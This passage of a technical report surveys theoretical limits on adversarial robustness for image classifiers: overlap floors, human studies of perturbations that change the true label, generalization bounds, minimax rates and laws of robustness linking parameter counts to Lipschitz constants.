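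The theorem also covers continuous distributions, including those with an h of 0. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. Inputs of both classes can occur anywhere on the line, so h is 0. The lowest robust error at radius ρ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2 − ρ. This error is 2.3% without an adversary, 6.7% at a radius of 0.5, 16% at 1 and 50% at 2. Overlapping classes can therefore have a low robust error if the radius is small and few inputs fall where both classes are plausible.

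With several features, the best classifier may change with the radius. Suppose one feature has means of ±2 and 100 others have means of ±0.2, all independent with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that weights every feature by its mean has a clean error of 0.23%, the lowest possible. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.2 can cancel the difference between the classes in all 100 weak features at once, which raises this classifier's error to about 10%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 2.3% and a robust error of 3.6%, the lowest possible at that radius. No classifier here achieves both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error. Yang and colleagues argue that image classification has no such inherent trade-off. The classes overlap in a similar theoretical example they examine, but are separated in their image datasets.

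### Floors computed for image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the floor for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, using 2,000 training images per class. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the floor was almost always 0 until the radius reached 0.5. At that radius the adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the floor is 50%. For an ℓ2 adversary, the floor reached 50% at a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Yet adversarial training failed to converge beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

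These values are floors on the error for the sampled images. On average, a sample's floor is no higher than the population's, because the best classifier for a sample can fit patterns that occur in it only by chance. A floor of 0 on training images is therefore weak evidence about the population. For the 50,000 noise images at a radius of 0.3, the sample floor would be 0, while the population floor would be 50%.

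With more than two classes, matching pairs is not enough. Suppose three equally likely inputs from three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1. The balls around them overlap in pairs from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but all three share a point only once the radius reaches about 0.58. Between these radii, a classifier can be right half the time by choosing at random between the two possible classes wherever two balls overlap. A classifier that doesn't randomise can be robustly correct on only one of the three inputs. Once all three balls share a point, no classifier can have an error below 2/3.

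In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) handle such cases by listing every group of inputs from different classes whose balls share a point. In each group, the probabilities of a robustly correct answer can add up to at most 1. Maximising the average probability under these constraints is a linear program, and its solution gives the exact floor for the sample. The full program is too large for ten classes, so they bound the floor from below using only small groups, and from above by a separate method. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, they found about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million groups of four, but adding these to the pairs did not change the lower bound.

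| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Floor on the training set | Error of the best certified classifier they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

The CIFAR-10 result also applies to the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because that ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, so overlap cannot explain these classifiers' errors on the training images. In a smaller task with three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues could not get an adversarially trained network's error much below 60% at a radius where the lower bound on the error was close to 0. They suggest that either the network could not represent a good enough classifier or the training procedure failed to find one.

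### Perturbations that change the true label

Robust error compares the prediction at a perturbed input with the original label, which makes sense only if no perturbation within ρ changes what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A model that still predicts 3 is robust by the usual definition, but its prediction is wrong.

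To measure how often this can happen, they changed each of 100 MNIST test digits towards the closest image of a different digit that their program found in the dataset, allowing for small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

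| ℓ∞ radius | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

No label changed among 100 unaltered digits. Under the usual definition, a classifier that always agrees with people would be counted as wrong on every digit whose label changed. Based on the digits altered by hand, its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4 could not be much above 12%.

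An existing network nevertheless had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at this radius. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its answer even when the digit has changed. A certificate based on L has the same limitation.

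Undefended networks did better on these digits. Of the digits that people relabelled at a radius of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

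MNIST allows such excessive robustness because it contains few digits that lie between two classes. Its images are centred and straightened, so a network can fit them all without learning where a 3 turns into a 5. When the researchers rotated and shifted the training images, networks were harder to make robust at large radii, and their labels matched people's more often. But at large training radii, they still did worse than an undefended network.

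Another norm would not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show that an ℓ2 perturbation of length 19 can replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. An ideal distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because the nearest labelled image would then always have the right label.

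For CIFAR-10, they cite earlier studies in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people and perturbations of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that labels can change at the commonly used radius of 8/255. Their best network correctly classified 93.68% of the clean test images and 73.71% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The team considered an image valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this criterion, 727 were invalid. Some showed no clear object, and in 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same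 mistake as the network.

If people had recognised all the other 7,371 images, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. They predict by extrapolation that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the human figure, even with unlimited data and computation.

The human figure is a rough estimate because it comes from three people on the research team. Some of the 10% error is unrelated to the attack, since the same people also misread some of the clean versions. But the attack targeted a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figure does not measure how people would perform against an adversary who targeted them directly. Such an adversary could probably change more labels.

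### Which limit applies first

At common radii, label changes limit robust accuracy before separation or overlap does. On CIFAR-10, the estimated half-separation is about 27/255, and the overlap floor on the training set is 0 at 8/255, but about 7% of the attacked test images no longer fit their labels at that radius. On MNIST, the estimated half-separation is 0.37, but people relabel between a fifth and a quarter of the altered digits at a radius of 0.3. The human study did not include the smaller MNIST radius of 0.1, so it does not show whether labels change there.

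Bartoldson and colleagues' network made most of its CIFAR-10 errors on attacked images that still passed their validity test. These 1,902 errors amount to about 19% of the test set. Label changes account for the remaining errors.

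## How sample size limits the Lipschitz constant

The limits on the Lipschitz constant L so far assume that we know the population. A learner has only n training examples, so its robust training error may be low even when its robust gap is large. This sets a further upper limit on L, because a model with a larger L can fit more of the chance patterns in the sample.

In many dimensions even a large sample is sparse, so a function with a modest Lipschitz constant, L, can fit noise. Suppose 4,096 inputs form an even grid in a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, with two inputs along each side, so that neighbours are 0.5 apart. If we label each input −1 or +1 by coin toss, a function with an L of 4 can fit all the labels, because it can change by 2 over a distance of 0.5. An L of 1 guarantees only that a function can reach ±0.25 with the correct signs. If the same inputs were spread evenly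 along a line of length 1, fitting the coin tosses could require an L of 8,192.

Rademacher complexity measures this ability. We toss a coin to assign +1 or −1 to each training input, multiply each sign by a function's output at that input, and average the products. The complexity of a class is the expected value of the highest average any function in it can reach. For outputs between −1 and +1, the 12-dimensional example has a complexity of 1 when L is 4 and at least 0.25 when L is 1.

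The same definition applies to a class of losses. If labels and outputs lie between −1 and +1, squared losses lie between 0 and 4, and Mandal and colleagues use a standard inequality that holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

robust gap ≤ 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the robust losses) + 4√(log(1/δ)/2n)

With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is 0.02, so whether the bound is useful depends on the Rademacher complexity. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) point out in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that this complexity also gives the right order for the largest generalization gap in a class. A much better bound would therefore have to exclude some of the functions in the class.

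### Counting Lipschitz functions

Infinitely many functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, but a finite list can approximate them all. The covering number at accuracy η is the length of the shortest list for which each of these functions is within η of some function on the list. Mandal and colleagues bound this number for functions with values between −1 and +1 on a connected d-dimensional domain of diameter D, the largest distance between two inputs.

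Their proof spreads reference points over the domain so that every input is within η/(8L) of one of them. It then rounds the function's value at each reference point to a multiple of η/4. Neighbouring reference points are at most η/(4L) apart, so the function changes by at most η/4 between them, and the rounded value by at most two steps. Once we know the rounded value at one point, its neighbour has only five possible values. Two functions with the same rounded values differ by at most η/2 at any input, so one of them can stand for both on the list. The length of the list therefore grows roughly as 5 to the power of the number of reference points, which is at most (1 + 16LD/η)^d. This gives

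log(covering number) ≤ c·((1 + LD)/η)^d

where c depends only on d. When LD is large, doubling L multiplies this bound by almost 2^d, which is 4,096 in 12 dimensions.

A list of N functions with values between −1 and +1 has a Rademacher complexity of at most √(2·log N/n). A coarse list is short but leaves a large approximation error, while a fine list is long. Chaining, a standard technique that adds up the contributions of successively finer lists, gives the best compromise. For d ≥ 3, the robust gap is at most of order

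(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d)

The full bound also contains terms of order 1/√n, which shrink faster than the n^(−1/d) term. The grid example shows that the order n^(−1/d) is unavoidable for this class. Neighbours on a grid of n inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart, so functions with Lipschitz constant L can take values of about ±L·n^(−1/d)/2 at the grid points, with any pattern of signs.

The bound is small only if 1 + LD is well below n^(1/d). With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 39 in three dimensions but only 2.5 in 12 dimensions, where ten times as many examples would raise it by just 21%. If d were 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, n^(1/d) would be about 1.004, and the bound would be uninformative for every function. Bounds of this kind can be informative for images only if the images vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates.

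A steep model can have a small gap even when its bound is large. The earlier step function, for example, has an L of 100 and no gap. The bound is large because it has to cover every function with the same L, including those that fit noise with steep slopes between neighbouring inputs.

### Why the radius does not worsen the bound

Although an adversary makes each loss depend on the function's values throughout a ball, Mandal and colleagues show that two values per ball are enough to analyze the complexity of the losses. Let f⁺(x) be the highest value of f within ρ of x, and f⁻(x) the lowest. These upper and lower envelopes are no steeper than f. If x moves a short distance, the whole ball moves with it, and the value at each point of the ball changes by at most L times that distance. The highest and lowest values therefore also change by at most that amount.

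The squared distance from a label is largest at one end of a range of outputs, so

robust loss at (x, y) = max { (f⁺(x) − y)², (f⁻(x) − y)² }

In the earlier example with f(x) = 3x and a radius of 0.1, the envelopes are 3x + 0.3 and 3x − 0.3. At input 0.5 with label 1.4, their losses are 0.16 and 0.04, so the robust loss is 0.16, as before.

Every robust loss is thus the larger of two clean losses, both from functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The proof bounds the complexity of these maxima using the identity max(u, v) = (u + v + |u − v|)/2. Taking the absolute value cannot increase Rademacher complexity, so the complexity of the maxima is at most the sum of the complexities of the two classes, which is a factor of 2 here because the classes are the same. The squared loss multiplies this bound by at most 4, because its slope is at most 4 when outputs and labels lie between −1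 and +1. The robust losses therefore have at most eight times the complexity of the functions themselves, whatever the radius.

A large radius can even make the losses simpler. If the adversary must stay inside the domain and ρ is at least D, every ball contains the whole domain. Both envelopes are then constant, and the complexity falls to order 1/√n. The model's robust error may still be very high, since the adversary can move any input anywhere in the domain.

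The radius does raise the robust training error. Adding the bound on the gap to the earlier bound on that error gives, up to terms of order 1/√n,

robust test error ≤ (√clean training error + Lρ)² + C·(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d)

where C depends only on d. A larger L increases both terms, unless it also lowers the clean training error. A smaller radius relaxes the limit on L in the first term but not in the second, while a larger sample relaxes only the limit in the second. If ρ is close to 0, the sample size alone determines how large an L this bound permits.

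### Linear models and neural networks

For some other model classes, the radius and the dimension do increase the bound. Yin and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with an ℓ∞ adversary, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one, and that it grows with the dimension unless the ℓ1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values) is bounded.

The dimension d enters through the score. For weights w, the adversary lowers the score of the right class by ρ‖w‖₁ at every input. The average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n in size, so a function that has to match the signs can gain up to about ρ‖w‖₁/√n from this shift. If only the Euclidean length of w is capped, at W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, and the extra complexity can reach ρW√d/√n. Capping ‖w‖₁ itself removes the factor √d.

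The model's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is ‖w‖₁. If we measure L in the adversary's norm, the extra complexity is therefore at most about Lρ/√n, which has no explicit dependence on the dimension. The factor √d appears when we limit the model in one norm and the adversary in another. Mandal and colleagues use the Euclidean norm for both.

The class of Lipschitz functions is also much larger than the class of linear functions without an intercept. Shifting a Lipschitz function up or down by a constant does not make it steeper, so the class already contains the shifts that an adversary produces. Shifting a linear function without an intercept takes it out of its class, which is why the radius adds to the complexity there. In the Lipschitz class, any such addition of order 1/√n would be negligible compared with n^(−1/d).

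For images, an adversary adds only modestly to the complexity of a linear classifier. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with 3,072 coordinates, the added complexity is at most about 1.74·W/√n. If pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the ordinary complexity can be as high as 28·W/√n, and the adversary adds about 6% to that figure. This cannot explain the gap of about 50 percentage points that Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, though their model was a deep network.

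In other settings, learning with an adversary requires many more examples. Yin and colleagues cite a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about two classes that follow spherical normal distributions in d dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough to classify clean inputs well, but robust classification needs a number proportional to √d. However, Yin and colleagues also cite a result by Cullina and colleagues that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. VC dimension is a measure of complexity that usually depends on the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues consider Rademacher complexity more informative here because it depends on the size of the weights.

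For neural networks, they prove a lower bound on the adversarial complexity that again grows with the dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, they also derive an upper bound that does not explicitly depend on the dimension if the first layer's weights have a bounded ℓ1 norm. This bound uses a substitute loss that is at least as large as the true adversarial loss. In their experiments, penalizing the ℓ1 norm reduced the adversarial generalization error, and this error grew with the number of input features.

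*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains why extending such results to deeper networks took longer. The worst perturbation for a linear function has a simple formula. Earlier work extended this approach to two-layer networks, but an exact formula becomes intractable in deeper ones. The paper claims the first bound on adversarial Rademacher complexity for deep networks. The envelope argument doesn't require a formula for the worst perturbation and applies to any network whose Lipschitz constant we can bound. However, it treats the network as an arbitrary Lipschitz function, so it cannot use anything else we know about the architecture.

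### The lowest error a learner can guarantee

A bound on the gap that holds for every function in a class may be too pessimistic about a good learning method. The minimax risk is the lowest average error that any method can guarantee for every target in a class. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) determines how this risk depends on the sample size and the radius. It assumes that the inputs are spread over the d-dimensional unit cube without large empty regions or concentrations, and that each label is the target's value plus random noise.

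They compare the model's output at the perturbed input, f̂(x′), with the target's true value at the original input, f(x). The adversary does not know the noise in the label. For squared loss and a Lipschitz target, the minimax risk is of order

ρ² + n^(−2/(d+2))

This risk excludes the noise. If the risk is R and the adversary sees the label, the robust error as defined in this report is at most (√R + σ)², by the triangle inequality.

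The theorem hides constants, including the target's Lipschitz constant K, but a standard calculation shows how K enters. To estimate the target at a point, we can average the labels of all training examples within a distance b. The target changes by at most Kb over that distance, which contributes a squared error of up to K²b². About n·b^d examples lie in the window, so the noise contributes about σ²/(n·b^d). Setting the two contributions equal gives the best b, and the resulting error is of order K^(2d/(d+2))·n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from a factor that depends on the noise. Together with the effect of the perturbation, the risk is of order

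K^(2d/(d+2))·n^(−2/(d+2)) + (Kρ)²

The sampling term, on the left, comes from having a limited number of noisy examples. The perturbation term, (Kρ)², would remain even if we knew the target exactly. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) shows this for the largest error over all inputs. At each perturbed input, the best prediction is halfway between the target's highest and lowest values within the radius ρ. Its largest error is half the difference between them, which is at most Kρ. For the target |x|, the values within ρ of 0 run from 0 to ρ, so the best prediction at 0 is ρ/2, although the true value is 0. As functions of the input, the highest and lowest values each have a Lipschitz constant of at most K, so the best predictor, which is their average, does too.

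The 2024 paper also turns this into a learning method, which estimates the target in the usual way and then replaces the estimate at each point with the midpoint of its highest and lowest values within the radius. In a simulation with 200 examples and two input variables, this reduced the adversarial risk from 0.0273 to 0.0221. Penalizing the slope of each local fit reduced it only to 0.0271. Peng and Yang explain that the penalty limits the slope of each fit but not the differences between fits at neighbouring points, which an adversary can exploit.

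### When more data stops helping

The two terms are equal at the crossover radius, which is n^(−1/(d+2)) for K = 1, ignoring constants. With 60,000 examples in 12 dimensions, this radius is 60,000^(−1/14), or about 0.46, and each term is about 0.21. The following values also use K = 1.

| Dimension d | Sampling term at n = 60,000 | Crossover radius at n = 60,000 | Examples needed to lower the crossover radius to 0.1 |
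|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 10 thousand |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 100 thousand |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.25 | 100 million |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 100 trillion |

These values are order-of-magnitude estimates because the true constants could change them considerably. The radius is a Euclidean distance, and in 12 dimensions an ℓ∞ adversary reaches a distance of 0.46 by changing each coordinate by 0.13.

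More data shrinks the sampling term but not the perturbation term, so it can reduce the total error substantially when the radius is below the crossover. At a radius of 0.1 in 12 dimensions, the sampling term is about 20 times the perturbation term of 0.01. At a radius of 1, the perturbation term is 1 and the sampling term is 0.21, so unlimited data would remove less than a fifth of the total error.

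Increasing the target's Lipschitz constant K increases both terms. In 12 dimensions, doubling K multiplies the sampling term by about 3.3 and the perturbation term by 4, which lowers the crossover radius from 0.46 to about 0.41. Extra smoothness, such as bounded higher derivatives, reduces only the sampling term. With 60,000 examples, going from one order of smoothness to three reduces the sampling term from 0.21 to about 0.03 and the crossover radius from 0.46 to 0.16.

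Peng and Yang's 2025 method divides the cube into cells and fits one polynomial in each, using the examples within a window around the cell. The learner also has to choose the window's width. Below the crossover radius, the usual width of about n^(−1/(d+2)) is good enough. Above it, the width should grow in proportion to the perturbation radius ρ. The wider window averages over more examples, and the error it adds is no larger in order than the error the adversary already causes.

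A low clean error alone does not guarantee the robust rate. Peng and Yang give an example in which the target is 0 everywhere and the estimate is wrong only at a huge number of isolated, evenly spaced points. The average clean error is 0 because a random input almost never hits one of these points, but an adversary with a tiny radius can always reach one. Limiting L rules out such estimates, because a function with limited L that is wrong at one point is also wrong nearby. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training achieves the minimax rate.

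### Excess risk of neural networks

*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) analyses neural networks trained adversarially under a limit on their Lipschitz constant. A network's adversarial excess risk is its robust error minus the lowest possible robust error. It arises because the sample is finite and because a network may be unable to represent the target exactly. Earlier bounds covered only the error from the finite sample.

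For losses with a bounded slope, such as the hinge loss, and a Lipschitz target, their upper bound is, up to a logarithmic factor, of order

n^(−1/(2d+3)) + ρ·n^(−(d+2)/(2d+3))

With 60,000 examples in 12 dimensions, the first term is about 0.67 and the second about 0.003·ρ. Both shrink as the sample grows, but Peng and Yang's perturbation term does not. The two results are consistent because Liu and colleagues subtract the lowest possible robust error, which includes the damage that no model can avoid. In the earlier regression example, with the target y = x and a radius of 0.2, the best line has a robust error of 0.04. Its excess error is 0, but more data would not reduce its robust error.

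In 12 dimensions, the first term has an exponent of 1/27, so it shrinks much more slowly than Peng and Yang's sampling term, which has an exponent of 1/7. The two terms are not directly comparable because the losses differ. Liu and colleagues' result is also only an upper bound, so trained networks may do better.

Adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy in this analysis. The bound on the adversarially trained network's clean excess risk is of order n^(−1/(2d+3)) + ρ, and more data does not shrink the ρ term. For squared loss, the bound on the distance between the network and the target contains a term of order ρ·n^((d+1)/(2d+5)), which grows with the sample size. In 12 dimensions with 60,000 examples, this term is about 139·ρ, so the bound is informative only for very small radii.

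## How steep a function must be to fit noisy labels

A function with a small Lipschitz constant L can fit only part of the noise in n training labels. To fit more of it, a model needs an L above some minimum. A law of robustness is a theorem that gives such a minimum. These laws concern training error on inputs that no adversary has perturbed, and they use a small L as a proxy for robustness.

### The law for isoperimetric inputs

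Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so a model with about n parameters should be able to fit n labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit takes many more, about n times the number of input dimensions d. Their theorem covers labels between −1 and +1 with a noise level σ² above 0, and a class of models with p parameters. With high probability over the sample, every model in the class with a clean training error of at most σ² − ε has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at least order

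(ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each. For a model with p = 60,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is 28. It falls to 1 only when p reaches nd, or about 47 million parameters.

The theorem requires label noise because without it the target itself might be a flat function that belongs to the class and fits every label. It also assumes that the parameters are moderate in size and that adjusting them slightly changes the outputs only slightly. Neural networks with bounded weights and inputs meet this condition. The remaining assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs.

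### Isoperimetry

Under an isoperimetric distribution, a function that is not steep takes nearly the same value at almost every input. Formally, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies, for every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant of the distribution. Suppose c is 1, d is 784 and L is 1. The probability that the output differs from its mean by 0.25 or more is then at most 5 in 100 billion. If L is 10, the formula gives a value above 1 and so no restriction. The same happens in 12 dimensions even when L is 1.

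The typical deviation from the mean is about L/√d. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.036 in 784 dimensions. The function that returns the first coordinate therefore hardly varies over most of the sphere, even though its L is 1.

Isoperimetric distributions include uniform distributions on spheres and cubes scaled to a diameter of 1, and normal distributions with a variance of 1/d in each coordinate. Data in well-separated clusters are not isoperimetric, since a fairly flat function can be −1 on one cluster and +1 on another. The theorem therefore also allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, if there are few clusters compared with the number of examples. Some curved surfaces inside the input space also qualify, with the surface's dimension replacing d.

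### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

Bubeck and Sellke start with a single function, chosen before the data are drawn. Suppose each label is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The function's mean is at least 1 away from one of these values, say +1. The function can then equal +1 only at inputs where it exceeds its mean by at least 1, and isoperimetry makes such inputs rare. With L = 10, c = 1 and d = 784, their probability is at most 4%. About half of the n labels are +1, and the function must equal +1 at all of the corresponding inputs. Because the inputs are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of fitting the whole sample is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

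The next step is a union bound, which adds up the chances of all the functions in a class. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one fits the sample is at most

N·exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A class that can fit random labels must therefore have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about √(nd/log N).

A model with p continuous parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates all of them. With 1,000 values per parameter, the grid contains N = 1,000^p functions, so log N is about 7p and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/p). A finer grid changes this bound only by a logarithmic factor.

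The full theorem also covers partial fits. Let g(x) be the best possible prediction at x, the mean of the label there, and let z be the noise, the label minus g(x). Then

training error = average of z² + 2 × average of z(g − f) + average of (g − f)²

The first average is close to σ², and the last cannot be negative. The noise is uncorrelated with g, so the average of zg is close to 0. A training error of σ² − ε therefore requires the average of zf to be at least about ε/2, which means that the model's outputs must correlate with the noise. (Bubeck and Sellke prove ε/4, to allow for chance deviations in the other averages.)

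For a function fixed in advance, this correlation is typically about σL/√(nd), because the function's outputs vary by about L/√d around their mean. The best of exp(p) functions can have a correlation about √p times the typical value. Setting √p·σL/√(nd) equal to ε and solving for L gives the law.

The bound depends on the size of the weights because larger weights or more sensitive outputs require more grid points. For a network with D layers, this weakens the bound to order √(nd/(Dp)). The bound barely depends on depth if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate. Without any limit on the weights, the law fails, because a single parameter could index a huge list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that can fit at least three quarters of the random labels in a sample.

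If only s of a network's p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a factor of about log p. A small network distilled from a large one therefore gains little from the original's size unless the original was exponentially large.

### A function that reaches the bound

The order of the bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions. Two such points are nearly at right angles and about 1.41 apart, so with high probability all training inputs are more than 1 apart, unless n is exponentially large in d. We can then place a cone of radius 0.5 at each training input, with the label as its height. The cones do not overlap, so the function fits every label exactly, and its L is at most 2. Bubeck and Sellke do the same with smooth bumps. The construction stores d coordinates and one label per example, or n(d +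 1) numbers, which matches the roughly nd parameters the law requires for a constant L.

The same idea works for a smaller model if the inputs are first projected onto a fixed subspace with about p/n dimensions. Going from 784 dimensions to 49 shrinks typical distances by a factor of 4, so the cones must be at least 4 times as steep. The law also gives a factor of √(784/49) = 4. For 60,000 examples, this model needs 3 million parameters instead of 47 million.

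### Inputs without isoperimetry

Real images may not be isoperimetric. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. For models with p parameters of moderate size, they prove that fitting below the noise level requires an L of at least order

ε·√(n/p)

again apart from logarithms. The factor √d is missing because outputs need not concentrate around their mean. All that remains is that two outputs can differ by at most L times the diameter of the input space.

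von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, point out how little such an argument can achieve. Outputs between −1 and +1 never differ by more than 2 anyway, so a limit on L helps only if L is below 2 divided by the diameter. For a ball of radius 1, that means an L below 1. If the bound exceeds 1, then the class has so few parameters that essentially none of its members can fit the noise, however steep they are. With isoperimetry, the limit on L helps up to about √d, or 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels.

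Wu and colleagues call their bound tight, citing an earlier construction of two-layer networks with L of order √(n/p). That order cannot be right for isoperimetric inputs and moderate weights, where Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound is larger by a factor of √d. The discrepancy may come from counting neurons instead of parameters, since each neuron in the first layer has d weights.

Their second law does not depend on the number of parameters at all. We can derive it by turning round the upper bound on the gap between population error and training error. No function has a population error below σ², so a model with a training error of at most σ² − ε has a gap of at least ε. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 in three or more dimensions, the covering-number argument shows that every function with Lipschitz constant L has a gap of at most about C·L·n^(−1/d), leaving out smaller terms. Combining the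 two gives ε ≤ C·L·n^(−1/d), and therefore

L ≥ (ε/C)·n^(1/d)

The argument counts all functions with a given L, so adding parameters cannot lower this bound.

The order n^(1/d) is again the best possible. In the earlier 12-dimensional grid of 4,096 inputs, n^(1/d) is 2, and an L of 4 was enough to fit every coin toss. Wu and colleagues likewise show that an L of at most 2·n^(1/d) is enough for some evenly spread samples.

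### The size of the bounds for an image dataset

The following values are for 60,000 examples and a model with 1 million parameters, and leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on ε and σ. A dimension of 784 treats every MNIST pixel as independent, while 12 is a rough estimate of the number of independent ways the images vary.

| Quantity | d = 784 | d = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| √(nd/p), isoperimetric inputs | 6.9 | 0.85 |
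| √(n/p), any bounded inputs | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| n^(1/d), any bounded inputs and any model | 1.01 | 2.5 |

As the dimension increases, the first quantity rises and the third falls. More dimensions make a smooth function's outputs concentrate more tightly, so a model with a fixed number of parameters has to be steeper to fit the noise. They also put the training inputs farther apart, so a model of unlimited size can be flatter. With ten times as many examples, the first two quantities grow by a factor of 3.2 in either case, while the third grows far less.

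None of these values is a proven minimum for L, because the constants in the theorems make the guarantees very weak. Bubeck and Sellke's version with explicit constants multiplies the bound by ε/100 or less. For 60,000 examples and an ε of 0.1, its limit on the failure probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. In 12 dimensions, Wu and colleagues' second law guarantees only that L is at least 0.003, even if ε is 1, its largest possible value. Raising that lower bound to 1 would take about 10^35 examples. The laws therefore describe how the required steepness changes with n, d and p, but give little information about its size for a particular dataset.

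### Overfitting and good prediction

A law of robustness gives the steepness a function needs to overfit, but a function can predict well with less. In the earlier example where nine labels in ten are +1 and σ² is 0.36, the best model outputs 0.8 everywhere. Its L is 0, and its error on new data is 0.36 at any perturbation radius. The laws place no condition on this model because its training error is not clearly below the noise level. To reach a training error of 0.26 on 60,000 isoperimetric inputs with 784 dimensions, a model with 1 million parameters would need an L of order (0.1/0.6) × 6.9, or about 1.1. The extra steepness would only fit noise, so it would not help on new data.

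Conversely, if we cap L below the minimum for a given ε, the model cannot fit the noise, and its training error stays above σ² − ε under any training procedure. Bubeck and Sellke restate their law as an upper bound on the gap between clean test and training error, of order L·√(p/(nd)) when p is large. For the MNIST-sized example with 784 isoperimetric dimensions and an L of 1, this bound is about 0.15. A standard bound of order √(p/n), which ignores L, would be about 4, which is too large to be useful.

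They also note that a model might not need so many parameters if training stopped once the error reached the noise level. An earlier study of robust overfitting found early stopping effective.

Wu and colleagues argue from their second law that big data can hurt robustness, because more examples in the same space lie closer together. They suggest that reducing a very large training set may help. Removing examples makes the noise easier to fit with a flat function, but it leaves the target just as steep and widens the gap between training and test error. A model that fits the labels only down to the noise level does not have to become steeper as the sample grows.

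By contrast, another theorem in the same paper shows that for any learning method whose output has an L of 1, there is a distribution in 12 dimensions on which the method's expected error is at least 0.25 above the noise level if it sees fewer than 8.4 million examples. The proof also allows distributions that place opposite labels so close together that no function with an L of 1 could fit them, even with unlimited data, so sample size is not the only obstacle in this worst case.

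Even when a model fits the noise, having enough parameters does not ensure a small L. The laws are necessary conditions, and training may still find a steep function in a class that contains flat ones. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues, which found that enough parameters did ensure a small L for one type of very wide network but not for random-features models, in which only the last layer is trained.

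### Parameter counts for MNIST and ImageNet

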